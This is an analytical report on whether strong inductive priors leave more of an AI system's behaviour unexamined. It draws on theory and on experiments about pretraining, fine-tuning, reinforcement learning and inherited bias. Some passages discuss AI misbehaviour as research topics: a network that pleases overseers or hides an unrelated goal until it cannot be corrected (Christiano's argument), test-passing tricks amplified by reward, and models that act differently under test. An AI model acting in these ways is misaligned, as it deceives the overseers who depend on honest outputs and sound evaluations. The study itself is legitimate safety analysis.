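# Do stronger inductive priors leave more of a learned system's behaviour unexamined?

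## What is a prior, and which behaviour counts as unexamined?

In machine learning, a prior is everything that shapes how a system behaves before it sees the data for its task. The word comes from Bayesian statistics, where it means the probability someone gives to each hypothesis before looking at the evidence. Engineers use it more loosely, and often say "inductive bias" for the same thing. The neuroscience paper *Neural rhythms as priors of speech computations* describes priors as initial assumptions that narrow the range of functions a model might learn and so speed up training. A prior is strong when it settles much of the behaviour in advance, so the system needs little task data.

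The AI assistants in everyday use have strong priors. Their developers first train a network on a very large amount of text and images, then train it to be an assistant. The network already has a lot of behaviour when this second stage begins. Nobody chose most of it item by item, and some of it may not show until a user encounters it. Whether a stronger prior leaves more behaviour unexamined depends on what "more" means.

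An Italian speaker who takes up Spanish has a strong prior. The student can guess thousands of words before any lesson covers them, and most of the guesses are close. Some are wrong. In an example from *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks*, the student says *cane* for "dog" instead of the Spanish *perro*. After ten lessons, the Italian speaker and a Japanese classmate may do equally well on a test of what was taught. But the Italian speaker can also talk, usually correctly, about subjects the teacher has never heard either student discuss, while the Japanese speaker mostly falls silent.

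### How developers build a modern system

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides AI development into stages. Developers first collect and clean data. They then pretrain a network on billions or trillions of examples, usually by training it to predict the data piece by piece. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad capabilities but is not yet an assistant or an agent.

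Post-training turns the base model into a product. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Developers then add software such as filters, web access and a chat interface, release the system and keep updating it. Different companies sometimes carry out different stages, so the people who fine-tune and test a model may not have been involved in its pretraining.

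According to the report, developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets the specification they have in mind. The same specification guides both, so training and testing tend to cover the same situations. A kind of situation that nobody thought of when writing the training data therefore has a fair chance of being missing from the tests too.

Developers of most commercial models keep the proportions of this work secret. The Allen Institute for AI, however, published the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 family of language models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that base training of the larger model took about 47 days, with the main pretraining run covering 5.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Post-training took about nine days, including repeated trial runs and evaluations. The team later continued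 the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 chips, compared with 1,024 for most of pretraining. This extension used roughly 12 per cent as much chip-time as the main pretraining run.

Time and tokens are crude measures of influence, since a short post-training stage can change a model's manner completely. The balance between stages is also shifting. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. The stages also overlap. Ettinger and colleagues put instructions and worked reasoning into roughly the last 100 billion tokens of base training to prepare the model for post-training. Some of what looks like a base model's natural behaviour therefore comes from this kind of preparation.

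### Where a prior comes from

Pretraining is the largest source of prior in current systems, and three others matter besides.

Demonstrations are recordings of a person or another system doing the task, which the learner imitates. They act as a prior when more training follows, as when a robot first copies a human operator and then practises alone. The learner picks up the demonstrator's habits along with the skill, including habits unrelated to the task. For language models, the demonstrator is often a stronger model, and the method is then called distillation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions cases where as few as 1,000 examples were enough to fine-tune a highly capable model. A set that small cannot contain the whole skill, so most of it must have been in the model before fine-tuning.

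A world model is a learned model that predicts what happens next. An agent can plan with it, train inside it or be tested in it, and may pick up its errors. For example, if developers build a world model from video of dry roads and train a driving agent inside it, the agent may brake well on dry roads but brake the same way on ice.

The last source is a meta-learned initialization, a set of starting weights (the adjustable numbers inside a network) that developers have trained on many tasks so that the network can learn a new one from a few examples. *Complex computation from developmental priors* compares such a network to an infant, who is born ready to learn any language but knows none. An outer training loop, analogous to evolution, produces the starting weights, and an inner loop, analogous to childhood, adapts them to each task.

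In a related form of meta-learning, the weights stay fixed after training. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* illustrates this with coins. A network trained on sequences of tosses from many coins, each with its own bias, learns to infer a new coin's bias from its tosses. In effect, it has learned a prior over coins. Such a prior can go wrong. If every coin in training favoured heads, an ideal predictor would never come to expect tails, however many tails it saw.

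Training from scratch, which means training on the task from random starting weights, gives up all of this, so it usually needs far more task data. It still involves a weaker prior. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) reviews a proof that, in wide networks, functions that much narrower networks could also compute occupy disproportionately large regions of the possible weights. A random search through the weights is therefore more likely to find a simple function. In the same paper, the prior can include earlier training data, or the weights that encode it, when training starts from a pretrained model. Every system therefore has a prior, and strong and weak priors differ in degree.

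How much of a prior survives training is a separate question. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) finds that a network trained in small steps can fit its data perfectly while keeping a large trace of its random starting weights. For pretrained weights, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) worked out the answer exactly for a very simple kind of network in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*. Depending on the scale of the initial weights, the fine-tuned result either relies on what pretraining supplied or is the same whatever the pretraining was.

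### Exercised and unexamined behaviour

In the rest of this report, behaviour is exercised if it belongs to a kind of situation that occurred in fine-tuning or evaluation, and unexamined if that kind occurred in neither. For a system trained from scratch, training on the task replaces fine-tuning in this definition.

Situations that occurred only in pretraining do not count as exercised. A base model's training data may have included ten thousand arguments between landlords and tenants, and these will have shaped what it does when a tenant asks for help. But in pretraining the model was predicting text, and nobody checked how it would act as an adviser. If no tenant appears in fine-tuning or in the tests, the model's behaviour towards tenants is unexamined, however much text about them was in the pretraining data.

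The definition sets a low bar, since a kind of situation counts as exercised even if it came up only once among millions of training examples that no person read. It is also vague about what makes two situations the same kind. "Questions about tax" could be one kind or five hundred, and a developer can make coverage look better by using broad categories. A comparison of two systems makes sense only if it uses the same categories for both.

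Some categories are hard to cover with tests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now more commonly distinguish between tests and real use. If a model behaves differently when it takes a situation to be real, then requests it takes to be real form a separate category, which ordinary tests do not cover even when they use the same requests. This contributes to what the report calls the evaluation gap, the failure of pre-release tests to reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be after release.

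### One example, three answers

In this example, which uses invented numbers, two systems might each meet 1,000 kinds of situation. System A, trained from scratch, is competent in 120 of them, and its developers have exercised it in 100 of those. System B, which is pretrained, is competent in 800, and its developers have exercised it in 200 of those. "Competent" means only that the system does something coherent and effective, so writing a persuasive fraudulent email counts.

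| Kinds of situation (invented numbers) | System A, from scratch | System B, pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Competent | 120 | 800 |
| Competent and exercised | 100 | 200 |
| Unexamined | 900 | 800 |
| Unexamined, competent | 20 | 600 |
| Unexamined, not competent | 880 | 200 |

The coverage reading of the question counts unexamined situations. On this reading B, the system with the stronger prior, does better, leaving 800 situations unexamined while A leaves 900. The difference comes from B's developers having exercised more situations, not from the prior itself. They may have done so because a system that can do more attracts more uses and testers. The result could easily have gone the other way, since a strong prior also lets a developer finish with very little task data, and a developer in a hurry might stop there.

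Counting only competent behaviour reverses the order. A acts competently in 20 of its unexamined situations and B in 600, which is 17 per cent of everything A can do and 75 per cent of everything B can do. On this reading, unexamined behaviour is much more closely linked to the prior, because a strong prior is meant to supply ability that the task data did not. To match A's 20, B's developers would have to exercise 780 kinds of situation, which would remove much of the saving that made pretraining attractive.

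Most people ultimately care about harm, and neither count is enough to determine it. Harm depends on how often each situation arises, how likely the system is to behave badly in it, and how much damage that behaviour does. Incompetence can also be dangerous, since a robot arm that hasn't learned what to do near a person may still move and hit them.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one in 100 of the competent unexamined behaviours is harmful, and one in 50 of the incompetent ones. A then has about 18 harmful unexamined behaviours and B has 10, so B looks safer. But if a harmful competent behaviour does ten times the damage of a harmful incompetent one, as a working cyberattack does more damage than a broken script, the ranking reverses. Counting the damage from one harmful incompetent behaviour as one unit, A's total is about 20 and B's is 64. The ranking therefore depends on how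 severe we assume competent harms to be, and we seldom have good estimates of any of these quantities for real systems.

Pretrained systems can therefore have more untested abilities and still fail less often in unfamiliar conditions. Evidence on the competence reading is the easiest to find, because researchers can take a finished model and look for abilities that its tests missed. Evidence on harm is scarcer, and it is a mistake to treat evidence of untested abilities as evidence of harm, or the reverse.

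### Christiano's argument about priors

Alignment theory asks how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, argued in the 2020 essay *Better priors as a safety problem* that fitting a neural network to data implicitly uses the wrong prior, one that does not match what people actually believe about the world.

The argument concerns questions whose answers nobody can check. A summary in the Alignment Newsletter calls information accessible if people can check it directly, or if a model trained on other accessible information would successfully transfer to it. A person's private thoughts are a standard example of inaccessible information. On questions that people can check, a network that gives true answers may score the same as one that gives whatever answers look best to its overseers. Which policy the network learns then depends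 on the prior, and Christiano thought the second might well be simpler. A network might also have some unrelated goal and predict accurately only while accuracy served that goal, then stop once nobody could correct it.

This argument is much more about the harm unchecked behaviour can do than about how much behaviour goes unchecked, and it applies to networks trained from scratch as much as to pretrained ones. The harm depends on which behaviour the prior favours where nobody is checking. Christiano's remedy was a better prior, one closer to human judgement, so the essay doesn't support the idea that weakening a prior makes a system safer.

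A companion essay, *Learning the prior*, proposed a way to get there. Let D be the data in hand and D* the new questions, which may differ from D in kind. Instead of training a network on D and hoping that it copes with D*, search for a background model Z, a body of assumptions and facts written so that people can use it. People judge how plausible Z is, P(Z), and how well it predicts each known answer y from its question x. The best Z is the one that maximises

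log P(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z),

with the sum running over D. People then use that Z to answer a random sample of the new questions, and a network learns to imitate them on the rest. The network never has to extrapolate from one kind of question to another. People do that part.

People would struggle to estimate P(Z). Z would have to be huge, perhaps a library, to compete with an ordinary network. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later commentary, argues that people can take in only a small part of something that large at once. They can look up what they need for one prediction, but the scheme also requires them to judge how likely the whole of Z is to be true. If Z contained 1,000 independent statements, each 99 per cent certain, the chance that all of them were true would be about 1 in 23,000.

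Real statements depend on one another, so that figure would also be wrong, and judging the statements a few at a time does not recover the right figure. The commentary shows this with an example along these lines. When a four-sided die is rolled, any two of the events "1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "1 or 4" happen together a quarter of the time, and so do all three. If "2 or 3" replaces "1 or 4", any two still happen together a quarter of the time, but all three never do. Someone who checked only the pairs could not tell the two cases apart.

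## What decides behaviour that the training data leave open?

Two rules can agree on every training example and disagree elsewhere, like the truthful network and the overseer-pleasing one in Christiano's argument. Bayes' rule shows what happens to such a pair. For hypotheses A and B and data D,

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(D | A) / P(D | B)].

The left side gives the odds of A against B after seeing the data. The first bracket on the right gives the odds before seeing the data, and the second compares how probable the data are under each hypothesis. If the data are equally probable under both, the second bracket equals 1 and the odds don't change. A hypothesis that was three times as likely as its rival remains so, whether D holds a hundred examples or a trillion.

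Suppose two driving policies are identical except that A slows down on ice and B doesn't. Data from a million kilometres of dry road wouldn't change the odds of A relative to B, but data from a few icy bends may be enough to decide between them.

Developers train networks with gradient descent rather than Bayes' rule. Gradient descent starts with one set of weights and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the error on the training data. Something close to the odds argument still holds for gradient descent, and for simple models there is an exact version.

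### Directions that the data never test

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The corner pixels are black in every image, so their value is zero. A network multiplies each pixel by a weight, so the corner weights have no effect on its output during training, and the data cannot favour one value of a corner weight over another. In a Bayesian neural network, which averages its predictions over a probability distribution of weights, the corner weights therefore keep their prior distribution after training.

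This matters when noise lights up the corners of the images. A Bayesian network and an ordinary one did about equally well on clean digits, but on noisy ones the Bayesian network got 43.2 per cent right and the ordinary one 70.6 per cent. The ordinary network benefited from weight decay, a common training penalty that pulls weights towards zero unless they help fit the data. Without it, the corner weights stay at their starting values. The same reasoning applies to any combination of input features that never varies across the training inputs.

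Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, proved the corresponding result for gradient descent. Their model, logistic regression, sorts inputs into two classes by a weighted sum of d features. Theorem 4.1 gives the weights at the end of training:

ŵ = u + P⊥w₀.

Here ŵ is the list of learned weights and w₀ the list of starting weights, whether random or pretrained. The training inputs all lie in a k-dimensional space W, where k is smaller than d. P⊥w₀ is the part of w₀ that is orthogonal to W, and so to every training input. The remaining term, u, lies in W and depends only on the training data.

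The proof uses the fact that each example changes the weights by a multiple of its own input, so every step of gradient descent lies in W and the part of w₀ orthogonal to W never changes. Exactly one set of weights in W minimises the training loss, and with a suitable step size, the part of the weights in W converges to it from any starting point.

The theorem requires the logistic loss, which measures error, to have a minimum. If some weighted sum separates the two classes perfectly, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so training never reaches a minimum. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) gives the matching result for linear regression with squared error, which avoids this problem and makes the arithmetic easier.

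### A worked example

Take a model with three weights and two training examples. The input (1, 0, 0) should give 1, and (0, 1, 0) should give −1. The model's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃, so half the sum of the squared errors is

½(w₁ − 1)² + ½(w₂ + 1)².

The third weight doesn't appear in the loss, because the third feature is zero in both examples. If the weights start at (0.5, 0.2, 3) and the step size is 0.5, the first step moves them to (0.75, −0.4, 3) and the second to (0.875, −0.7, 3). Each step halves the distance from the first two weights to 1 and −1, and leaves the third at 3.

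| | Start at (0, 0, 0) | Start at (0.5, 0.2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights after training | (1, −1, 0) | (1, −1, 3) |
| Answer to (1, 0, 0), in the training data | 1 | 1 |
| Answer to (0, 1, 0), in the training data | −1 | −1 |
| Answer to (1, 0, 1), not in the training data | 1 | 4 |

Any weights of the form (1, −1, c) fit the data perfectly. *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* (2018) explains that, in linear regression, gradient descent ends at the perfect fit nearest to its starting point.

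The data give no reason to prefer 1 or 4 as the answer to (1, 0, 1). Whether the second start was a good prior depends on whether the third feature should count for 3 or for nothing. Starting at zero also assumes something, namely that the third feature doesn't matter, and that assumption is dangerous if the feature marks a person standing in a robot's path.

The number of open directions is d − k, here 3 − 2 = 1, whatever the starting weights. The starting weights affect only the value the trained model has along the open direction. With the model and the task data held fixed, pretraining therefore leaves as many directions open as a random start does, so strong and weak priors don't differ on the coverage reading. They can differ on the readings that count competent or harmful behaviour, because those depend on the value along the open direction.

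The data can determine a model's behaviour in a situation nobody has examined, so an unexamined situation need not involve an open direction. No training example has both of the first two features, yet both models output 0 for the input (1, 1, 0) because the data determine the weights on both features.

Starting weights are only one part of a prior. Architecture is another, and it can change how many directions the data leave open. In this example, a model without the third weight would have none. Izmailov and colleagues describe a practical case in convolutional networks, which slide the same small filter across the whole image. These networks have no separate weights for the corner pixels, so black corners need not leave a direction open. Patterns that never vary among the small patches the filter covers can still leave other directions open.

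### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

In reinforcement learning the model has no correct answer to copy, only a reward for its own outputs. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy under reward alone is to produce the single highest-scoring output every time. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model, or whichever model the training starts from. Training then maximises

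E[r(x)] − β KL(p, p₀).

Here x is an output, r(x) is its reward, and p₀ and p are the probabilities that the starting model and the model in training give to each output. E is the average over outputs drawn from p. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far p has moved from p₀, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The best possible result is

p(x) = p₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak and colleagues read this as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the same formula separately for each prompt. For two outputs a and b it gives

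p(a) / p(b) = [p₀(a) / p₀(b)] × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β),

so outputs with equal rewards keep the odds they started with.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model solves a programming task properly 6 per cent of the time, passes the automatic tests by a trick 2 per cent of the time, and otherwise fails. The reward is 1 for either kind of pass and 0 for a failure. With β at 0.25, the ideal result is 62 per cent proper solutions, 21 per cent tricks and 17 per cent failures. The odds between solution and trick are still three to one, but the trick now appears in about one attempt in five, up from one in fifty, because it earns the same reward as a proper solution.

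If the base model never produces an output x, p₀(x) is zero, so p(x) is zero too, however high the reward. Exact zeros are rare, though. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that language models give some positive probability to every output the generation rules permit, so in practice "never" means too rarely to appear in a sample.

The formula could make even very rare outputs common. With β at 0.05, a reward of 1 multiplies an output's odds relative to unrewarded outputs by about 485 million, which would raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion output to about one in three. But actual training learns only from outputs the model has produced, and a run that draws a million outputs has about one chance in a thousand of drawing that one.

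Bad outputs can also go uncorrected because they are rare. A harmful answer that appears once in a million attempts has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in 100,000 training samples. If it doesn't appear, training doesn't penalise it, and a test of similar size will probably miss it too. Ten million user requests would then produce it about ten times. Developers choose the examples in supervised training, but in reinforcement learning the model generates them, so the prior also affects which behaviours appear in training.

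Measurements fit this picture fairly well. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) examined the points in a text where reinforcement learning had most changed a model's next-token predictions. In one training setup, only about 5 per cent of the new top-ranked tokens had a probability below 0.01 in the base model, and in another almost none did. But a series of plausible tokens can still form a very improbable text. For example, twenty tokens with a probability of 10 per cent each have a joint probability of one in 10²⁰. The finding therefore limits how new each token can be much more than how new a whole answer can be.

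The prior can even determine what a model learns on the tasks it is trained on. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that when the base model rarely gave correct answers, training tended to reinforce its most confident answer, even if that answer was wrong. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that this can happen in a toy problem. Training succeeds there if the base model uses the right approach often enough. Otherwise, it can reinforce poor approaches that sometimes reach the right answer.

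The formula is still an idealisation. If it held exactly, training could never lower a model's chance of finding a correct answer. But when Wu and colleagues compared a small reasoning model with its starting model on about 3,400 questions, with a thousand or more attempts at each, the reasoning model solved 48 questions that the starting model had not and failed 175 that the starting model had solved. Fan cautions that practical algorithms only approximate the ideal result. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit penalties have often made little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance from its starting point. Developers also compute no reward or penalty on prompts that never occur in training, so the model's behaviour on them depends on how the training generalises.

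### Three routes to more unexamined behaviour

The theorem compares systems that start differently but learn from the same data. In practice, a stronger prior also changes what developers do and what the system can do, so there are three ways it could leave more of the system's behaviour unexamined.

The most direct route is that a stronger prior reduces the task data developers need, so they may collect less. In a linear model, n examples fix at most n directions. With 1,000 features, 64 examples leave at least 936 directions open, whereas a developer who has to collect several thousand varied examples might leave none. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned an accurate hair-colour classifier on just 64 pictures. Izmailov and colleagues note that very small datasets are also more likely to contain combinations of features that happen never to vary. This route affects coverage, and developers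 can prevent the problem by collecting or testing more than they strictly need.

Pretraining also extends competence to more inputs. By Theorem 4.1, it does not change the final behaviour on inputs inside W, so any difference it makes lies outside the fine-tuning data. Pretraining therefore helps on inputs where nobody has checked the behaviour, such as the 600 situations in the earlier example where System B is competent but unexamined.

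Finally, many systems may share one prior. If ten companies fine-tune the same base model on data that leave the same direction open, the linear picture implies that all ten systems fill it in the same way. If any filling has a 10 per cent chance of being harmful, the expected number of harmful systems is one, whether the fillings are shared or independent. But the chance that all ten are harmful at once is one in ten with a shared filling, compared with one in ten billion with independent fillings. Sharing is therefore worse if people can cope with one failure at a time but not with ten. However, a single good audit of the base model could serve all ten companies.

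Systems trained from scratch may be less independent than they seem. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that models trained from scratch on the same data tend to be similarly sensitive to a given change of conditions, even when their architectures and training methods differ. Similar accuracy does not prove that the models fail on the same inputs, but it is a reason to doubt that ten of them would settle independently what the data leave open.

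The main counterargument is that a good prior extrapolates better. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to tell cats from dogs in daytime photographs. Trained from scratch, it may rely on features that fail at night, while pretraining on varied pictures can supply features that don't depend on the lighting. Nobody has examined how either model behaves at night, but the pretrained one is more likely to be right. The paper's image experiments broadly support this. In the worked example, a third weight of 3 is more accurate than a third weight of 0 whenever the true value is above 1.5.

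I therefore expect the harm reading to favour strong priors in many ordinary tasks, as long as pretraining resembled the conditions in which the system is later used.

 

Pretraining does little to correct faults in the task data. If 90 per cent of the cats in the training pictures are indoors and 90 per cent of the dogs are outdoors, a model can learn to tell them apart by the background. A prior can also lead a model to extrapolate badly. For example, a network that saw tennis balls in its pretraining pictures can stay sensitive to them after fine-tuning on a task that has none.

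### Where the linear picture fails

Deep networks multiply several layers of weights together, so what the data determine can't be cleanly separated from what the starting weights determine. In a network with output v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), for example, both features share the second-layer weight v. Suppose pretraining has set all three weights to 1, and fine-tuning uses a single example with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and a target output of 2.

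Gradient descent raises v and b₁ together until their product is 2, so each ends at about 1.41. It leaves b₂ at 1. But the network's response to the second feature is v times b₂, so this has risen from 1 to about 1.41 although no training example contained that feature. The change may be an improvement, if the new task requires stronger responses to every feature, or it may be a fault, and the training data don't test which it is.

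*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) proves that side effects of this general kind can do harm. In a two-layer linear model with good pretrained features, training all the weights distorts those features and gives worse results on data that differ a lot from the fine-tuning data. Training only the last layer does better on such data but worse on data similar to the fine-tuning data. Training the last layer first and then the whole network eases the trade-off.

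Anguita and colleagues show that pretraining can also influence fine-tuning when none of the pretrained network's outputs are kept. Before fine-tuning, they reset their simple two-layer networks to output zero for every input, so that pretraining could affect the result only through the size of the first-layer weights. Fine-tuning then finds the solution that fits the new data with the smallest total penalty, and a feature that pretraining used heavily can carry a lower penalty. If two features always occur together in the fine-tuning data, for example, the network tends to put more weight on the one that mattered more in pretraining.

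Whether pretraining has this effect depends on both the overall scale of the initial weights and the scale of one layer relative to the other. When pretraining has the effect, the network either keeps its pretrained features fixed or refines them further. The same settings also affected how well larger image networks and small transformers generalised.

In these simple networks, the same set of functions fits the data whatever the starting weights, so the number of directions the data leave open does not change. The network's behaviour in those directions depends on its architecture, the training method and the starting weights.

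Weight decay also matters, and its effect depends on how long training lasts. In the worked example, it would pull the third weight from 3 towards 0. To use invented numbers, a decay of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.00001 would reduce the weight only to about 2.97 after 10,000 steps. With thirty times the learning rate and fifty times as many steps, the weight would fall almost to 0. A short round of fine-tuning can therefore leave an untested part of the prior nearly intact, while a long one would erase it.

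## Do inherited behaviours survive fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning a linear model leaves its pretrained weights unchanged in directions the new data do not cover. This is not guaranteed in deep networks, so researchers test whether a behaviour learned in pretraining remains after fine-tuning on data that either do not bear on it or contradict it. The behaviour often remains when the data do not bear on it. Data that contradict it can remove it from the network's output but may leave the underlying ability in place, and a little more training can then bring the behaviour back.

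### Cues that image classifiers keep

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, started with networks pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, which include tennis balls and chain-link fences. They fine-tuned these networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, and then pasted a yellow disc or a chain-like pattern over the test pictures. On these altered pictures, the fine-tuned networks favoured some of the ten classes over others, while networks trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch still spread their answers almost evenly.

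An ordinary CIFAR-10 test would not have revealed the difference, because CIFAR-10 has no tennis balls or chain-link fences. The result is therefore relevant to the harm reading, not the coverage reading.

To study the effect under tighter control, the team planted its own cue. It put a small yellow square on some of ImageNet's dog pictures, left the labels correct and pretrained a network on the result. It then fine-tuned the network on other datasets, none of which contained the square. Finally, the team added a square to pictures the network had classified correctly and measured the share it now got wrong. This share was consistently higher than for a network pretrained on clean pictures. The effect was weaker when fine-tuning changed every layer than when it changed only the last, but it appeared in both cases.

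Putting squares on a small fraction of the pretraining pictures was enough to make the fine-tuned network sensitive to the square. Adding squares to more pictures made the original network more sensitive but had no clear effect on the fine-tuned one. At least for this cue, a developer could not have judged the risk from how common the square was in the pretraining data.

Salman and colleagues then tried to remove the bias by adding the square at random to fine-tuning pictures of every class, so that it no longer predicted the class. This worked when all the layers could change, but not fully when the features were frozen. The frozen layers probably still responded to the square, and the last layer could not separate that response from the features it needed.

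A more realistic experiment used CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. The researchers pretrained a network on pictures in which old men and young women were over-represented, and it learned to lean towards "old" for men and "young" for women. They then fine-tuned it on women only, half of them old and half young. It still leaned towards "old" for men, whether they fine-tuned only the last layer or the whole network. When they fine-tuned only the last layer, the bias remained even with equal numbers of men and women, balanced by age.

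### When new data overwrite an old bias

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, trained every layer and got more encouraging results. They pretrained one network to tell men from women, and three control networks to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces. They then fine-tuned each network separately on 11 other attributes, such as earrings or bags under the eyes, using 1,024 CelebA pictures for each attribute. They measured bias as the gap between women and men in false positives, where the network reports an attribute that isn't there. The gender-trained network ended up no more biased than the most biased control on seven attributes, but more biased on the other four.

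More data closed the gap between the gender-trained network and a control, after about 512 pictures for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes. With all of the roughly 130,000 pictures, even a network trained from scratch was as accurate and as biased as the pretrained ones. With fewer pictures, it was less biased but also less accurate.

Changing the mix of pictures used for fine-tuning also helped. In one test, women made up 20 per cent of the people with bags under their eyes in the fine-tuning data, and a widely used pretrained network called MoCo had a false-positive gap of 0.46 after fine-tuning. When Wang and Russakovsky raised that share to 30 per cent, the gap fell to 0.27 with no loss on a standard accuracy measure. At 40 per cent, the gap fell to 0.05 and the accuracy measure fell from 0.88 to 0.85.

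Wang and Russakovsky suggest that they reached a different conclusion from Salman and colleagues because the earlier team froze layers. That could explain why the age bias survived balanced data, but not why sensitivity to tennis balls survived in the CIFAR-10 experiment, where every layer was trained. The content of the fine-tuning data seems to matter more. Pictures of men and women with and without bags under their eyes provide direct evidence about whether gender should count in detecting those bags. CIFAR-10 provides no evidence about tennis balls, and wouldn't even if it were ten times larger. A developer can therefore overwrite a known bias with a few hundred or a few thousand well-chosen pictures, but can't do this for a bias nobody has thought of.

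Using the inherited cue can also improve performance on the fine-tuning data. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examines a network pretrained on ImageNet in which one component read the text that hospitals print in the corners of chest X-rays. It did so on 123 of the test images, or 61.5 per cent. After full fine-tuning on X-rays, it still did so on 121 of those images, and the overall rate rose slightly to 62.5 per cent. The corner text correlates with how common a disease is at each hospital, so reading it helps the network score well. It would also help on a test drawn from the same hospitals, so the fault might show only at a hospital that labels its images differently.

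A bias found after fine-tuning may be new rather than inherited. In *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning*, Ranjit, Ray and colleagues (2023) measured how closely networks associated pictures of women and of men with cars, surfboards and other objects. Networks pretrained on labelled pictures kept more of their old associations than those pretrained without labels. Networks fine-tuned on larger datasets were more likely to gain new associations.

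Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, looked for inherited bias in a more modern design and found no consistent pattern. They chose ten versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, so that accuracy was similar but levels of social bias differed. They connected each to the same language model and trained the connection to caption pictures and answer questions about them. None of their 28 correlations between bias before and after training was statistically significant. Training also made the ten systems' representations of pictures nearly identical, raising their average similarity from 0.940 to 0.994.

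This is evidence against automatic inheritance. The CLIP models stayed frozen, so freezing a model does not always preserve its bias. But with only ten models, a correlation must reach about 0.65 to be significant, and the strongest here was 0.61, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also measured bias in captioning and question answering, the tasks covered in training. Systems that behave alike on trained tasks may still differ on others.

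A network trained from scratch inherits no cues, but it may rely more on misleading cues in the task data. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) reports that this kind of shortcut learning was worse in networks trained from scratch than in fine-tuned ones. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) finds that networks inherit some reliance on position in the image from ImageNet pretraining, but that networks trained from scratch relied on position slightly more. These image experiments therefore favour neither side overall on the harm reading.

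### Biases that fine-tuning brings out

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning in language models by swapping datasets. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo and T5, each on its own instruction data and, separately, on the other's, with three random seeds per combination. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". Models that shared a base model had more similar biases than models that shared instruction data. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

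The grouping was loose. On a clustering score that runs from −1 to 1, grouping by base model scored 0.10 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.03. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so the swap shows the influence of the whole prior rather than the pretraining text alone.

Some of these biases were barely visible before fine-tuning. One test measures how much a conclusion's believability affects a model's judgement of a valid argument. The OLMo base model scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03. After their usual fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the two models' instruction data, most OLMo models stayed negative and most T5 models stayed positive. The base models apparently differed in a way that set the direction of the later bias, but testing only the base models would have revealed almost no bias.

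Fine-tuning can add biases as well as expose those already in the base model. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) finds that supervised fine-tuning raised the proportion of biased responses in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model from 17.8 to 35.8 per cent. The biases that persisted when the question was reworded were more likely to match an answer the base model already preferred. A developer who finds a bias that depends on the exact wording therefore has somewhat more reason to suspect the fine-tuning data.

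### Wrappers around old abilities

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied what happens inside a network when a behaviour disappears. They used small networks whose tasks they could define exactly.

In the main experiment, a network learned during pretraining to count particular letters in a string, mainly the letter a. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count b's. In one version, every fine-tuning string had exactly one more b than a's, so the network could learn to count b's or keep counting a's and add one. Given a string with four a's and five b's, both methods return 5. Given four a's and nine b's, the second method still returns 5 instead of the correct 9.

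When pretraining had included very little practice with b, the network tended to take the second route. Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper. The fine-tuned network computes g(f(x)), where f is the old ability (counting a's) and g is the wrapper (adding one). The old ability still runs, but the wrapper changes its output.

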